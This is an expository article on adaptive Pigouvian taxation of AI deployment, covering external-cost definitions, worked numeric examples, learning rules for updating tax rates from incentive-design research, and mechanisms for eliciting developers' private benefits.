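# Adaptive Pigouvian taxes on AI when the external cost has to be learned

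## How a tax can correct the harm that AI does to others

A Pigouvian tax is a tax on an activity that harms people who have no part in it. Whoever does the activity pays a tax on each unit equal to the cost that one more unit imposes on everyone else. Carbon taxes are the best-known example, and many countries tax petrol and alcohol partly for the same reason. Economists and legislators have recently asked whether such a tax could work for artificial intelligence, where a company that sells a model may leave other people to deal with some of the damage. Nobody knows how large that damage is, so under an *adaptive* Pigouvian tax the regulator sets a rate, watches what developers do and what harm follows, and repeatedly revises the rate.

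The idea of taxing an activity for the harm it does to others comes from the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who set it out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou looked at trades that serve a paying customer but also harm outsiders, who cannot make anyone compensate them. For example, a factory's smoke dirties a town's washing, and the sale of alcohol adds to the bill for police and prisons. Pigou proposed taxing such trades and subsidizing those that benefit outsiders without being paid for it.

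The *external cost* of an AI capability is the cost that deploying it puts on people who neither sell nor buy it. The *marginal external cost* is the external cost that one more unit of deployment adds. The *private marginal benefit* is what one more unit is worth to the developer and its customers, after the cost of running it and before any tax. A Pigouvian tax, strictly defined, is a tax per unit equal to the marginal external cost *at the socially best quantity*. The definition has to specify the quantity because the marginal external cost at today's quantity is usually different.

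### An example with numbers

Suppose one developer deploys q units of an AI capability. The first unit is worth about 100 dollars to the developer and its customers, and each further unit is worth a dollar less than the one before, so the private marginal benefit is 100 − q dollars. Each further unit also does more harm to outsiders than the one before, with a marginal external cost of (2/3)q dollars. An additional unit costs outsiders about 6.7 dollars around the tenth unit and about 60 dollars around the ninetieth.

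With no tax, the developer keeps deploying until another unit is worth nothing to it, which happens at 100 units. At that point, another unit would cost other people 66.7 dollars. After q units, one more is worth its cost to society only while its value to the developer, 100 − q, is larger than its cost to others, (2/3)q. The sensible stopping point is therefore 60 units, where both equal 40 dollars.

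If the regulator charges 40 dollars a unit, the developer keeps 100 − q − 40 dollars from each further unit. This reaches zero at q = 60, so the developer deploys 60 units. The *developer response* is the amount that a developer deploys at a given tax rate. Here, the response to a rate of t is 100 − t units.

The loss without the tax is the sum of what society throws away on each unit between 60 and 100. On any such unit the harm exceeds the benefit by (2/3)q − (100 − q), or (5/3)q − 100. That gap is zero at 60 units and 66.7 dollars at 100, and it grows in a straight line between them, so on a graph the loss is a triangle with a base of 40 units and a height of 66.7 dollars. Its area is ½ × 40 × 66.7, or 1,333 dollars. The totals agree:

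| | No tax | Tax of 40 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Units deployed | 100 | 60 |
| Worth to developer and customers, before tax | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| External cost | 3,333 | 1,200 |
| Net benefit to society | 1,667 | 3,000 |
| Tax paid | 0 | 2,400 |

The best tax leaves 1,200 dollars of harm in place, because removing more would reduce the benefit by more than it reduced the harm. The developer and its customers pay 2,400 dollars in tax, twice the remaining harm, because every unit is taxed at the amount of harm done by the sixtieth. This leaves them with 1,800 dollars, down from 5,000 before the tax. The 2,400 dollars is not a loss to society, since the government can spend it, but it explains why a developer might try to get the rate lowered.

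### Why the private and the social choice coincide

Write B(q) for the total private benefit and D(q) for the *damage function*, the total external cost as a function of the amount deployed. Society does best where B(q) − D(q) is largest. At that point a small change in q makes no difference to the total, so the two slopes are equal:

B′(q) = D′(q).

A developer facing a tax of t per unit wants B(q) − tq to be as large as possible, and by the same reasoning it stops where

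B′(q) = t.

If the regulator sets t equal to D′ at the best quantity, both equations have the same solution. This works even if the developer does not care about the harm or know that it exists. The regulator also does not have to work out which uses of the capability to give up. The tax makes the forty units that are worth least to the developer unprofitable, so the developer drops them.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, B′ must fall as q rises while D′ stays level or rises, so that the curves cross once, at the best level of deployment rather than the worst. Second, the developer must treat t as fixed, whatever it chooses to do. Third, it must deploy every profitable unit. A developer without competitors might hold some back to keep its price up, and a tax of 40 dollars would then reduce deployment too much.

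Even if all of that holds, to arrive at 40 dollars the regulator had to know how the harm, in dollars, grows with deployment, including at 60 units, a quantity at which nobody was operating. It also had to know what each unit was worth to the developer and its customers in order to find where the curves cross. And it had to be counting the right thing, so that fewer units really meant less harm.

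A regulator with only partial knowledge of the harm can set the tax too high. Suppose it has measured the harm perfectly at the present 100 units but knows nothing else, so it charges the measured 66.7 dollars per unit. The developer cuts back to 33.3 units, where one more unit would be worth 66.7 dollars and would cost outsiders only 22.2 dollars. Compared with the best level of deployment, society now loses about 593 dollars from too little deployment, down from the 1,333 dollars it lost from too much before the tax.

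Pigou may have anticipated this problem. Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian* argues that he did not trust politicians to get such calculations right, and expected them to drift towards creating loopholes for favoured groups and raising ever more revenue.

### Which harms of AI are external costs

Faivre and Cen (2026) acknowledge in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that no definition of an externality is universally accepted. Their working definition is an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect and that the people who cause it do not fully bear. They apply this definition to a long list of AI harms, from misinformation to loss of privacy. Misuse, electricity costs and job losses fit it to very different degrees.

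Misuse is the AI harm that best fits the idea of an external cost. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital neither sold nor bought the model, and the model's price doesn't cover the hospital's losses. Faivre and Cen count the direct damage of such attacks, the legal burdens, and what everyone else then spends on insurance and stronger defences. Before an attack, one can only estimate the expected harm, and they point out how hard it is to forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit. A flat tax per unit also charges the many harmless users at the same rate as the attacker.

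Electricity use, by contrast, is easy to meter but only partly an external cost. In Ohio, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by 27 dollars in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Rising bills of this kind do not seem to be the strong evidence of an externality that Faivre and Cen take them for. Some of the increase comes from more buyers competing for the same power, and the owners of power stations gain what households lose that way. Another part is a real cost that falls on the wrong people. When a utility builds lines and capacity for data centres that then use less than it forecast, it can recover the money from all its customers if its regulator agrees, including households whose own use has not changed. Ohio has addressed that part without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they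 contract for, for up to twelve years, whether they use it or not. To the extent that the rule works, the cost is no longer external, and adding a tax would charge data centres twice for the same harm.

Voters and legislators talk about job loss more than any other harm from AI, but economists dispute whether it is an external cost. Pigou called it a fallacy to count old producers' losses against a better method of production, because buyers gain whatever those producers lose through a lower price. If those losses counted, he observed, a railway company would have had to compensate canal owners before it could build. Economists now call a loss that reaches people only through prices a *pecuniary* externality, and they normally leave it out of the external cost.

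Suppose, for example, that a translator charges 50 dollars for a document and could earn 30 dollars doing something else in the same hours. An AI service can do the job for 15 dollars, and competition brings the price down to that. The client gains 35 dollars and the translator loses 20. Society is 15 dollars better off, because the job used to take 30 dollars' worth of human time and now costs 15 dollars. If the regulator treated the translator's 20-dollar loss as an external cost and taxed the AI service by that amount, the service would have to charge 35 dollars. The translator could undercut it, and the job would go back to the more expensive method.

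The translator still loses just as much, and that may be an excellent reason for the state to help. But the loss concerns how the total benefit is divided, and the Pigouvian argument is about whether that total is as large as it could be.

There are serious replies, and they all dispute that the gains and losses cancel. The translator in the example moves straight into other work at 30 dollars, whereas *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) starts from the observation that workers displaced by machines take a long time to find new jobs and can borrow very little in the meantime. Automation lowers these workers' incomes early on, while they are looking or retraining, and the compensating gains come later. To someone who cannot borrow, a dollar this year is worth far more than a dollar in ten years. Firms weigh present and future income as their shareholders do, and shareholders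 are not under this pressure, so firms automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow them down with a tax even if it gives no weight to equality. They also say that this case for a tax disappears if workers could have insured themselves in advance against the automation of their occupation, or if the government could remove the borrowing problem entirely with transfers.

The size of the gain from such a tax is less settled. When Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy, the best tax on automation began at about 5 percent, rose to 7 percent over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gained 0.80 percent, measured in consumption, while workers in other occupations and later generations lost a little, and the overall gain was 0.20 percent. The abstract of the previous year's version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022),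 had put the gain at 4 percent. This twentyfold difference between drafts is not evidence against the mechanism, but it is a concern for anyone using the model to set a tax rate.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) place the external cost in the sales that rival firms lose, because workers are also customers. For example, an industry might have five equal firms whose workers earn 100 dollars per task, spend half their income on the industry's products, and replace 40 percent of the pay they lose when AI takes a task. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.6 × 100, or 30 dollars. The firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears 6 dollars of it and its rivals bear 24. If AI does the task for 75 dollars, the firm saves 25 and automates, although the industry as a whole is 5 dollars worse off. Every firm has the same incentive,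 and in the simplest version of the model they all replace their entire workforces and earn less than if they had all held back. A tax of 24 dollars per task, equal to the loss that rivals bear, would stop the firms from automating.

Those 24 dollars may not be an external cost in Pigou's sense. In the basic model, the firms keep producing the same quantity, so the lost spending lowers the price of their goods, which benefits buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first measure the excess against a benchmark of the firms' joint profit, which leaves out that benefit. They respond that income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it. Normally interest rates would fall and somebody else would borrow and spend the money, but they argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or when the workers' loss is permanent. If they are right, the economy loses the spending and also output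 that people could have had, which is a real cost. Much of their case fails if lower interest rates restore the spending as usual.

Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour is not in itself an externality, but they count the lost payroll taxes and the extra spending on benefits as costs that an automating firm passes on to everyone else. The evidence so far suggests that AI will not cause a net loss to the public budget. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel report projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI reduces American federal debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points of national income over thirty years. The reduction is largest in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to people with the highest incomes.

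### Taxes that correct and taxes that raise money

Taxing AI became a political issue in the United States in 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use, Representative Greg Casar's call to tax tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and Senator Ron Wyden's interest in taxing technology companies to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Warren's aims include health care and guaranteed jobs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogues the options and lists further aims, including a fair share from profitable companies, fewer layoffs, a check on concentrated power, and making data centres bear the costs they put on their neighbours. The last of these is a Pigouvian aim. Most of the other aims are not, even if the taxed industry does some harm, without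 a further argument about who suffers that harm and how much of it one more unit of the taxed activity causes.

In the example, a tax of t dollars raises t × (100 − t), which is largest at a rate of 50 dollars whatever the external cost. The Pigouvian rate depends on that cost, and would be zero if the capability harmed nobody. If the harm were much worse, with a marginal external cost of 3q, the Pigouvian rate would be 75 dollars, deployment would fall to 25 units and the tax would raise 1,875 dollars, less than the 2,500 available at a rate of 50. Gordon and Patel make the general point that slowing AI down conflicts with raising revenue, since a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks the tax base. A tax on windfall profits takes a share of the developer's gain but leaves its best choice at 100 units, with all 3,333 dollars of harm.

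Raising money is a good reason for a tax, and Faivre and Cen defend AI taxes partly as a way to fund oversight and compensate the people AI harms. But a corrective tax is judged by its effect on deployment, not by how much it collects or who receives the money. The Pigouvian rate can even be negative, which makes it a subsidy, if an activity benefits outsiders on balance. The economist Brian Albrecht suggests in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that this may be true of computing power, because other firms learn from each firm's experience in building chips and training models.

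A regulator of AI therefore may not know whether the right rate is positive or negative, let alone that it is 40 dollars. It can post a rate, see how many units developers deploy, collect any evidence of harm, and post a new rate for the next round. Suppose it does this many times, while it and the developers watch each other equally closely and the technology keeps changing. Does the rate end up at the marginal external cost, and do developers' choices then match the ones that are best for everyone?

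## How the rate is updated, and when it settles at the right level

For one simple update rule the answer to both questions is yes, as long as certain conditions hold. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, imagine an operator who taxes a group of players while they are still working out how to respond to the tax. After each round the operator resets the rate:

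next rate = (1 − step size) × old rate + step size × marginal external cost at the quantity just observed

The regulator sets the next rate at tₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ)tₖ + βₖD′(qₖ), where k counts the rounds and the step size βₖ lies between 0 and 1. A step size of 0 leaves the rate unchanged, while a step size of 1 replaces it with the cost that the latest unit imposed on outsiders, D′(qₖ).

Maheshwari and colleagues define the externality more broadly, as the difference between what a player's last unit costs society and what it costs the player. If the social cost is the sum of the players' own costs and a separate harm to the public, the player's own marginal cost cancels out, leaving only the marginal harm. They give electricity use as an example. AI deployment has the same structure when the people it harms are outsiders, so the regulator needs to know the marginal harm, D′, but not the developer's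 own costs.

In the earlier example, the developer deploys 100 − t units at a tax of t, and the marginal external cost is (2/3)q. The regulator starts with no tax, so the developer deploys 100 units and the marginal external cost is 66.7 dollars. With a step size of 0.5, the regulator sets the next rate halfway between 0 and 66.7, at 33.3 dollars. The developer cuts back to 66.7 units, which lowers the marginal external cost to 44.4 dollars, and the regulator raises the rate to 38.9, halfway between 33.3 and 44.4. The next update brings the rate to 39.8, close to the best tax of 40.

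### Why a rate that stops moving is the right one

Under the update formula, the rate stops changing only if t = D′(q), whatever the step size. The developer chooses the quantity at which one more unit is worth exactly the tax, so B′(q) = t. So when the rate settles, B′(q) = D′(q), which is the condition for the best quantity.

The same argument works for many players who affect one another, each with its own rate. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If each player's rate equals its externality, each player's after-tax cost rises with its own quantity exactly as fast as society's cost does. At the equilibrium, therefore, no small change in the players' quantities helps society.

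The resting point might still be bad, so Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the social cost is *strictly convex*. Its graph is then shaped like a bowl, and any flat spot must be the bottom. This assumption fails when most of the harm comes from the first units. If the marginal external cost started at 120 dollars and fell by 1.5 dollars with each unit until it reached zero, the rule would have a resting point at a tax of 60 dollars, with 40 units deployed. Society would lose 400 dollars there, more than at any other quantity. In practice the rate would drift away from 60, but where it ended up would depend on where it started. A regulator that started with no tax would keep it at zero, and one that started above 100 dollars would stay at a rate that stops all deployment.

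They also assume that each rate leads to only one equilibrium, and that the equilibrium moves smoothly as the rate changes. If a rate allowed several equilibria, the same tax could produce a lot of deployment in one year and very little in another. Given both assumptions and a limit on how much each player can deploy, they prove that there is exactly one resting point, the social optimum.

### How large a step to take

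Whether the rate reaches that point depends on the step size. The table shows the rate in dollars after each round, for the original external cost and for a steeper one of 1.5q. With the steeper cost, the best quantity is 40 units and the best tax is 60 dollars.

| Round | (2/3)q, step size 1 | (2/3)q, step size 0.5 | 1.5q, step size 1 | 1.5q, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
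| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 0 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 39.8 | 150 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 0 | 59.8 |
| Best tax | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With the original cost and a step size of 1, the rate overshoots at every update, but by less each time. It never settles if the cost is the steeper one. With no tax, the developer deploys 100 units, and the last one costs outsiders 150 dollars. The regulator then charges 150 dollars per unit, the developer deploys nothing, the marginal external cost falls to zero, and the regulator removes the tax.

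This cycle is worse than a ban. In the rounds without a tax, the developer and its customers gain 5,000 dollars while outsiders lose 7,500, and in the other rounds nobody gains or loses anything. Society loses 1,250 dollars a round on average, whereas it would have gained 2,000 under the best tax.

If the marginal external cost rises by c dollars per unit, and each dollar of tax removes one unit, then each round multiplies the error in the rate by 1 − β(1 + c), where β is the step size. The error shrinks to zero only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size below 2/(1 + c). This limit is 1.2 with the original cost, so every permitted step size works, but it falls to 0.8 with the steeper cost.

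A regulator that does not know c cannot calculate the limit, but it can shrink the steps over time so that they are eventually small enough. Suppose it uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on with the steeper cost. The rate goes from 0 to 150, as before, and then to 75, 62.5 and 60.9. With these step sizes, the rate is the average of all the marginal external costs observed so far.

The steps must not shrink too quickly either. If the regulator had used steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on with the original cost, the rate would have stalled at about 37.5 dollars. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore require the step sizes to add up to infinity, which lets the rate move as far as it needs to. They also require the squares of the step sizes to add up to a finite number, so that random errors in the measured cost average out. Shrinking steps suit an external cost that stays constant. If the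 cost changes after the steps have become very small, the rate will be slow to follow.

### Why the rate has to move more slowly than developers adapt

In the table, the developer has fully adjusted by the time the regulator measures the harm. A real developer has computing contracts and commitments to customers that it cannot change at once. Suppose that in each round it closes only a tenth of the gap between what it deploys now and what it would choose at the posted rate. With the original cost and a step size of 0.5, the rate then goes to 33.3, 48.9, 55.2 and 56.7 dollars before it falls back towards 40. It overshoots because the regulator keeps measuring the harm from units that the developer is already withdrawing, and sets the rate as if those units would remain in use.

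Maheshwari and colleagues deal with this by making the regulator's steps shrink faster than the players' steps, so that the ratio of the regulator's step size to the players' approaches zero. The players then face a nearly constant rate and settle into their equilibrium for it, so the regulator observes equilibrium quantities. The proof therefore covers any learning method that would lead the players to equilibrium under a constant rate. In the example with one developer, slow adjustment only delays reaching the right rate, but when several developers react to one another as well as to the tax, a fast-moving rate is not generally guaranteed to get there.

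Even with slow updates, convergence also requires that the rate would return to its best level after being pushed away if the players were always at equilibrium and the rate moved continuously. This condition holds with one developer, because the marginal external cost at the quantity it chooses is higher than the tax when the tax is below 40 dollars, so the rate rises, and lower when the tax is above 40 dollars, so the rate falls. With many players, the condition has to be checked for each kind of game. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the rate converges from any starting point in one class of games with quadratic costs, but for road networks they prove convergence only for tolls that start close to the best ones.

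### Rules that follow the slope of social cost

In many earlier update rules, the regulator instead estimates how raising the rate slightly would change the total social cost, then moves the rate in whichever direction reduces that cost. This works in the example when the tax starts at zero. Raising the tax a little removes units that are worth almost nothing to the developer and cost outsiders nearly 67 dollars each, so the rate climbs to 40 and stops there.

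But suppose the rate starts at 120 dollars. The developer deploys nothing, and would also deploy nothing at 119 or 121. The social cost therefore has a slope of zero with respect to the rate, and the regulator leaves the tax at 120 forever. The rule of Maheshwari and colleagues lowers the rate, because the marginal external cost is zero when nothing is deployed. With a step size of 0.5, the rate falls to 60, then 43.3, then 40.6.

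Their counterexample has two roads between the same two places. The travel time on each road equals the share of drivers who use it, so the best outcome is an even split, with an average travel time of one half. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everybody takes the road with the lower toll and the average time is 1. A small change in either toll then moves nobody, so the slope of the average travel time is zero and a regulator who follows it stops there. Of all the tolls where the slope is zero, only equal tolls give the best outcome, and they are a vanishingly small part of the total. Under the externality rule, each toll moves towards the delay that one more driver causes the others. If the tolls start at 2 and 0 and the step size is 0.5, they become 1 and 0.5 after one round, are equal at 0.625 after two, and then fall together towards 0.5.

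How much this matters depends on where the regulator starts. A regulator that starts with no tax and changes the rate in small steps will probably never reach the flat region. But a single oversized step could move the rate there, and the regulator would then have no slope to guide it back. The regulator also has to know how strongly developers react to the rate, which the externality rule does not require.

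*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) avoids both problems by using the slope of the social cost with respect to quantities instead of the rate. The regulator raises the rate when one more unit would add to the social cost, and lowers it when one more unit would reduce that cost. The paper proves that this converges to the best rate for a broad range of private costs. The social cost must be strongly convex, each agent's costs must respond more to its own choice than to other agents' choices, and the rate must start in a region where no agent is at its minimum or maximum quantity.

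For developers that have adjusted to the tax, their rule is the same as the one Maheshwari and colleagues propose. One more unit of deployment adds D′(q) − B′(q) to the social cost. A developer that has adjusted has B′(q) = t, so this equals D′(q) − t, which is the gap that the externality rule closes. The 2026 proof therefore establishes much of what the earlier one left to be checked game by game. The rules differ only when a developer is still adjusting, or deploys either nothing or as much as it can.

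One can also search directly for the highest total welfare, without a formula for the marginal external cost. In *LOPT* ("Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax"), Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a software tax planner by trial and error. In each round of a game, the planner received the game's state and every player's action, set taxes and allowances, and was rewarded with the sum of all the players' rewards.

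In one game, two or three software agents try to leave a room. Whoever opens the door gets 10 points, but it opens only if enough of the others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. Selfish agents without a planner failed completely. The trained planner taxed the agent that escaped and rewarded those at the lever, and the agents then finished in a single step. In another game, five agents pick apples, which stop growing unless some agent cleans up waste, which earns it nothing. The planner taxed the pickers and rewarded the cleaners. In one run, one agent then cleaned full-time, two picked full-time, and two divided their time between the tasks.

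The theory supports this method less strongly than the game scores do. Hua and colleagues prove that the planner's best policy resembles a Pigouvian tax only when one ignores the agents' influence on one another, but that influence creates the problem in both games. The planner also receives every player's reward, including the losses of those harmed. An AI regulator would similarly need a running total of AI's benefits and harms to everyone, and it would have to try many bad taxes on real companies before finding a good one.

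### When the users differ

In work published in 2002 and 2005, the economist William Sandholm studied the opposite case, in which tolls adjust immediately and drivers adjust slowly. The toll on each road always equals the delay that one more driver causes at that moment. A driver who switches roads then gains as much as society does, so any switch that benefits the driver also raises welfare. If welfare has only one peak, traffic reaches it from any starting point.

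This reasoning holds only if all drivers value their time equally. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, gives an example with two equally sized groups of drivers, one of which values its time three times as much as the other. There are again two roads, and the travel time on each equals the share of drivers using it. In the best arrangement, the whole low-value group and a sixth of the high-value group take one road, while the rest of the high-value group takes the other, which is less crowded. Swapping the two roads gives an equally good arrangement.

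The point between these two optima where both groups split evenly is a saddle point, meaning that welfare rises in some directions and falls in others. The correct toll there is the same on both roads, so nobody has a reason to switch and traffic can stay there. The total cost of travel is 0.5, against 0.479 at the optima, a loss of about 4 percent. Traffic reaches the saddle point only from a thin line of starting points, and a slight disturbance moves it away. The failure is therefore mild in this example, but it occurs because social cost is no longer convex once drivers differ, and the loss may not be small in other cases.

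Fujishima's solution requires less observation, because the planner sees only the total traffic on each road and assumes that each road already has the mix of drivers it would have at one chosen optimum. With half the traffic on each road, the planner charges 0.32 on the road meant mostly for low-value drivers and 0.75 on the other, although the actual mix would justify 0.5 on both. These tolls are wrong at first, but they push the two groups toward different roads and become correct once the drivers have sorted themselves. Fujishima proves that this method always reaches the chosen optimum when there are two groups and two roads.

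This requires the planner to know in advance how much each group values its time, how large each group is, and what the best arrangement looks like. A regulator of AI might also find total usage easy to observe, but it has no data comparable to wage statistics for inferring the harm each type of user does.

### Learning the cost from traffic

A planner can learn the external cost itself if it can measure the harm to people. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) studies a planner that does not know how travel times depend on traffic. It posts tolls, waits for drivers to settle, and records the load and the delay on each road. Then it changes one toll very slightly. Dividing the change in delay on that road by the change in load gives the amount by which one more driver slows each of the others. Multiplying this by the number of drivers on the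 road gives the toll.

A small change in a toll may not move any drivers, as in the two-road trap. Cui and colleagues solve this by first adjusting tolls until some drivers are on the verge of switching. They prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than the square of the number of roads, divided by the loss the planner will accept. Doubling the number of roads may quadruple the number of rounds, but the number of possible routes, which can be enormous, makes no difference.

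The method was tested on simulated versions of a problem that goes back to Pigou, in which drivers choose between a road that always takes the same time and one that slows down as it fills. In the simplest version, the first road takes one hour and the second takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers on it. Without a toll, everybody takes the second road and every trip takes an hour. A toll on the second road worth half an hour of drivers' time splits the traffic evenly and cuts the average trip to 45 minutes.

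In the simulations, total welfare quickly approached its best value, but the learned toll was accurate only near the traffic level it produced and could be far off at other levels. This is good news for a regulator taxing AI, which needs to estimate the harm accurately only near the level where deployment settles, not learn the whole damage function. But if demand then jumped, the regulator would be taxing a level of deployment whose harm it had learned little about.

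### From traffic to a few AI developers

This evidence comes from theorems, simulated roads and computer games, not from taxes that anyone has paid. Much of it concerns large numbers of drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, whereas advanced AI comes from a few large companies.

*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, covers the closest case. In its model, a few firms sell the same product, and each firm's environmental damage grows with the square of its output. The paper proves that the externality rule converges if the damage rises steeply enough compared with the fall in price that each extra unit causes.

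But its social cost counts only the firms' profits and the damage, and leaves out the customers. Suppose two developers sell a service whose price in dollars, net of running costs, is 100 minus their combined output, and each developer's marginal external cost is four times its own output. The rule settles at a tax of 62.5 dollars per unit, with each developer deploying 12.5 units. Of that tax, 50 dollars covers harm to outsiders, and 12.5 dollars covers what the other developer loses from the lower price. Customers gain what that developer loses, so this loss is a pecuniary externality and does not belong in a Pigouvian tax. With customers included, each developer should deploy 16.7 units, and the right tax is 50 dollars. That is less than the marginal external cost of 66.7 dollars, because two developers without other competition already hold back output to keep the price up. The update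 rule can reach either tax, depending on whether the regulator includes customers in the social cost.

Whether the rate settles at the right level also depends on the kind of decision being taxed. Maheshwari and colleagues let each player choose any quantity along a scale, which suits a company deciding how much of a service to sell. Cui and colleagues point out that charging the marginal cost no longer improves efficiency in congestion games where a few large players each choose a single route, but they leave that case open. Deciding whether to release a model looks more like choosing a route, so one tax rate could support several different outcomes. The proofs also require players to respond to the current rate without trying to influence the next one, which is much more plausible for a commuter than for a company with a large tax bill.

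### What someone has to supply

Recent research has mainly reduced what the regulator must know about the agents it taxes. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the regulator infers the agents' private costs from their responses to random rates, which it tries less and less often. The average gap between what the agents do and what the regulator wants then shrinks to zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a similar method for agents who make choices over time and whose responses are noisy.

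In the work on regret, however, the planner already knows the social cost function and can calculate the ideal behaviour from it. In the example, this would be like a regulator that knows 60 units is the right amount and only has to discover that a tax of 40 dollars produces it. The externality rule requires less information, but the regulator still needs to know the marginal external cost at the current quantity in every round. Maheshwari and colleagues assume an *oracle*, a source that gives the correct figures for players' costs on request, and leave estimating those figures from players' behaviour to future research. On a road, the regulator can work out the marginal external cost from traffic counts and travel times, because the people who suffer the delay are the people on the road.

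If the figures are wrong, the rate still converges, but to the wrong level. Suppose the regulator's experts put the marginal external cost at (1/3)q, half its true value. With a step size of 0.5, the rate rises to 16.7, 22.2 and 24.1 dollars and settles at 25. The developer then deploys 75 units instead of 60, and society loses 187.5 dollars each round. The rate converges as smoothly as it does to the correct level of 40 dollars, and the developer's choices don't reveal the mistake because they depend only on the tax and on what the capability is worth to the developer and its customers.

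## What developers' responses reveal and what they do not

The regulator can't work out the external cost from its record of how much developers deployed at each tax rate, however many rounds that record covers.

Suppose the regulator knows that the marginal external cost is either (2/3)q or 1.5q, and wants to find out which. The private marginal benefit is 100 − q either way.

| Tax per unit | Units deployed | Harm from the last unit, if (2/3)q | Harm from the last unit, if 1.5q |
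|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 150 |
| 20 | 80 | 53.3 | 120 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| 60 | 40 | 26.7 | 60 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.3 | 30 |

The regulator sees only the first two columns, which are the same in both worlds, but the best tax is 40 dollars in the milder world and 60 in the harsher one. If the regulator charges 40 dollars in the harsher world, the developer deploys 20 units too many. The last of these units does 50 dollars more harm than good, so society loses ½ × 20 × 50, or 500 dollars. If the regulator charges 60 dollars in the milder world, the developer deploys too little and society loses 333 dollars.

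The developer's choice does not depend on the damage function, so each new tax rate only gives the regulator one more point on the private marginal benefit curve. More rounds make the estimate of that curve more precise, but a regulator that began by thinking the two worlds equally likely would still think so after a thousand rounds. The update rule of Maheshwari and colleagues avoids this problem only by using its oracle.

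Still, the private marginal benefit is one of the two things the regulator needs to know, and developers have good reasons not to disclose it. Economists who study pollution have spent decades working on ways to elicit it.

### When the regulator knows the damage function

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, consider a regulator that knows how much harm each quantity does, but not what a firm would lose by cutting back. They propose a tax schedule instead of a single rate. The total tax equals the total harm, so the tax on each additional unit equals the harm it adds.

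In the milder world, q units do q²/3 dollars of harm in total, and the regulator charges that amount. The developer deploys until 100 − q equals (2/3)q, at 60 units. It pays 1,200 dollars, half of what it would pay under a flat tax of 40 dollars per unit.

The regulator never had to know what the units were worth to the developer. Suppose a better model comes out and the private marginal benefit rises to 150 − q. Under the same schedule, the developer expands to 90 units, which is the new best quantity. A flat tax left at 40 dollars would lead to 110 units and a loss of 333 dollars, and a legal limit left at 60 units would cause a loss of 750 dollars. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the schedule requires less knowledge than a flat rate or a limit. To choose the best rate or limit, the regulator also has to know which private benefit curves are likely.

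Schedules are harder to use when several developers cause the harm together, because the right rate for each depends on how much the others deploy. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the regulator could calculate the rate at the end of each period, once every firm has reported. It could also announce a flat rate in advance and revise it each period, which is an adaptive tax. They expect the rate to soon approach the marginal harm, though they concede in their notes that a small number of firms might behave strategically. A regulator that limits deployment to 60 units doesn't learn in this way, because it will see 60 units whatever they are worth.

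If the regulator is unsure about the harm, Kaplow and Shavell recommend a tax schedule equal to the expected harm. With the two worlds equally likely, the expected marginal external cost is (13/12)q, so the developer deploys 48 units and pays 52 dollars on the last one. Society loses 120 dollars in the milder world and 80 in the harsher one, an average of 100. A flat tax of 40 would lose 250 on average, and a flat tax of 60 would lose 167. The schedule minimizes the average loss given the regulator's current beliefs, but the developer's responses don't improve those beliefs, so the average loss of 100 dollars recurs each round until somebody measures the harm.

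### Asking developers what deployment is worth

The regulator could also ask developers for their private marginal benefit before it posts any rate, but they might lie. In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel published a scheme meant to give firms an incentive to report honestly. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006) sets it out step by step. Each firm reports its marginal benefit curve. The regulator adds the curves together and finds the quantity at which one more unit is worth as much as the harm it does. It issues that many tradable licences and promises to buy back any unused licence at a price equal to the marginal harm at that quantity.

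Suppose many small developers together have a private marginal benefit of 100 − q in the milder world. If they report honestly, the regulator issues 60 licences with a buyback price of 40 dollars, and the licences trade at 40 dollars. If they exaggerate and report 150 − q, the regulator issues 90 licences and offers 60 dollars for unused ones. No developer will sell a licence to another for less than 60 dollars, so the developers use 40 licences and return 50. If they understate and report 80 − q, the regulator issues 48 licences, and scarcity drives the price to 52 dollars. Because either lie raises the price above 40 dollars, a developer that has to buy its licences at the market price does best to be honest if it expects the others to be honest too.

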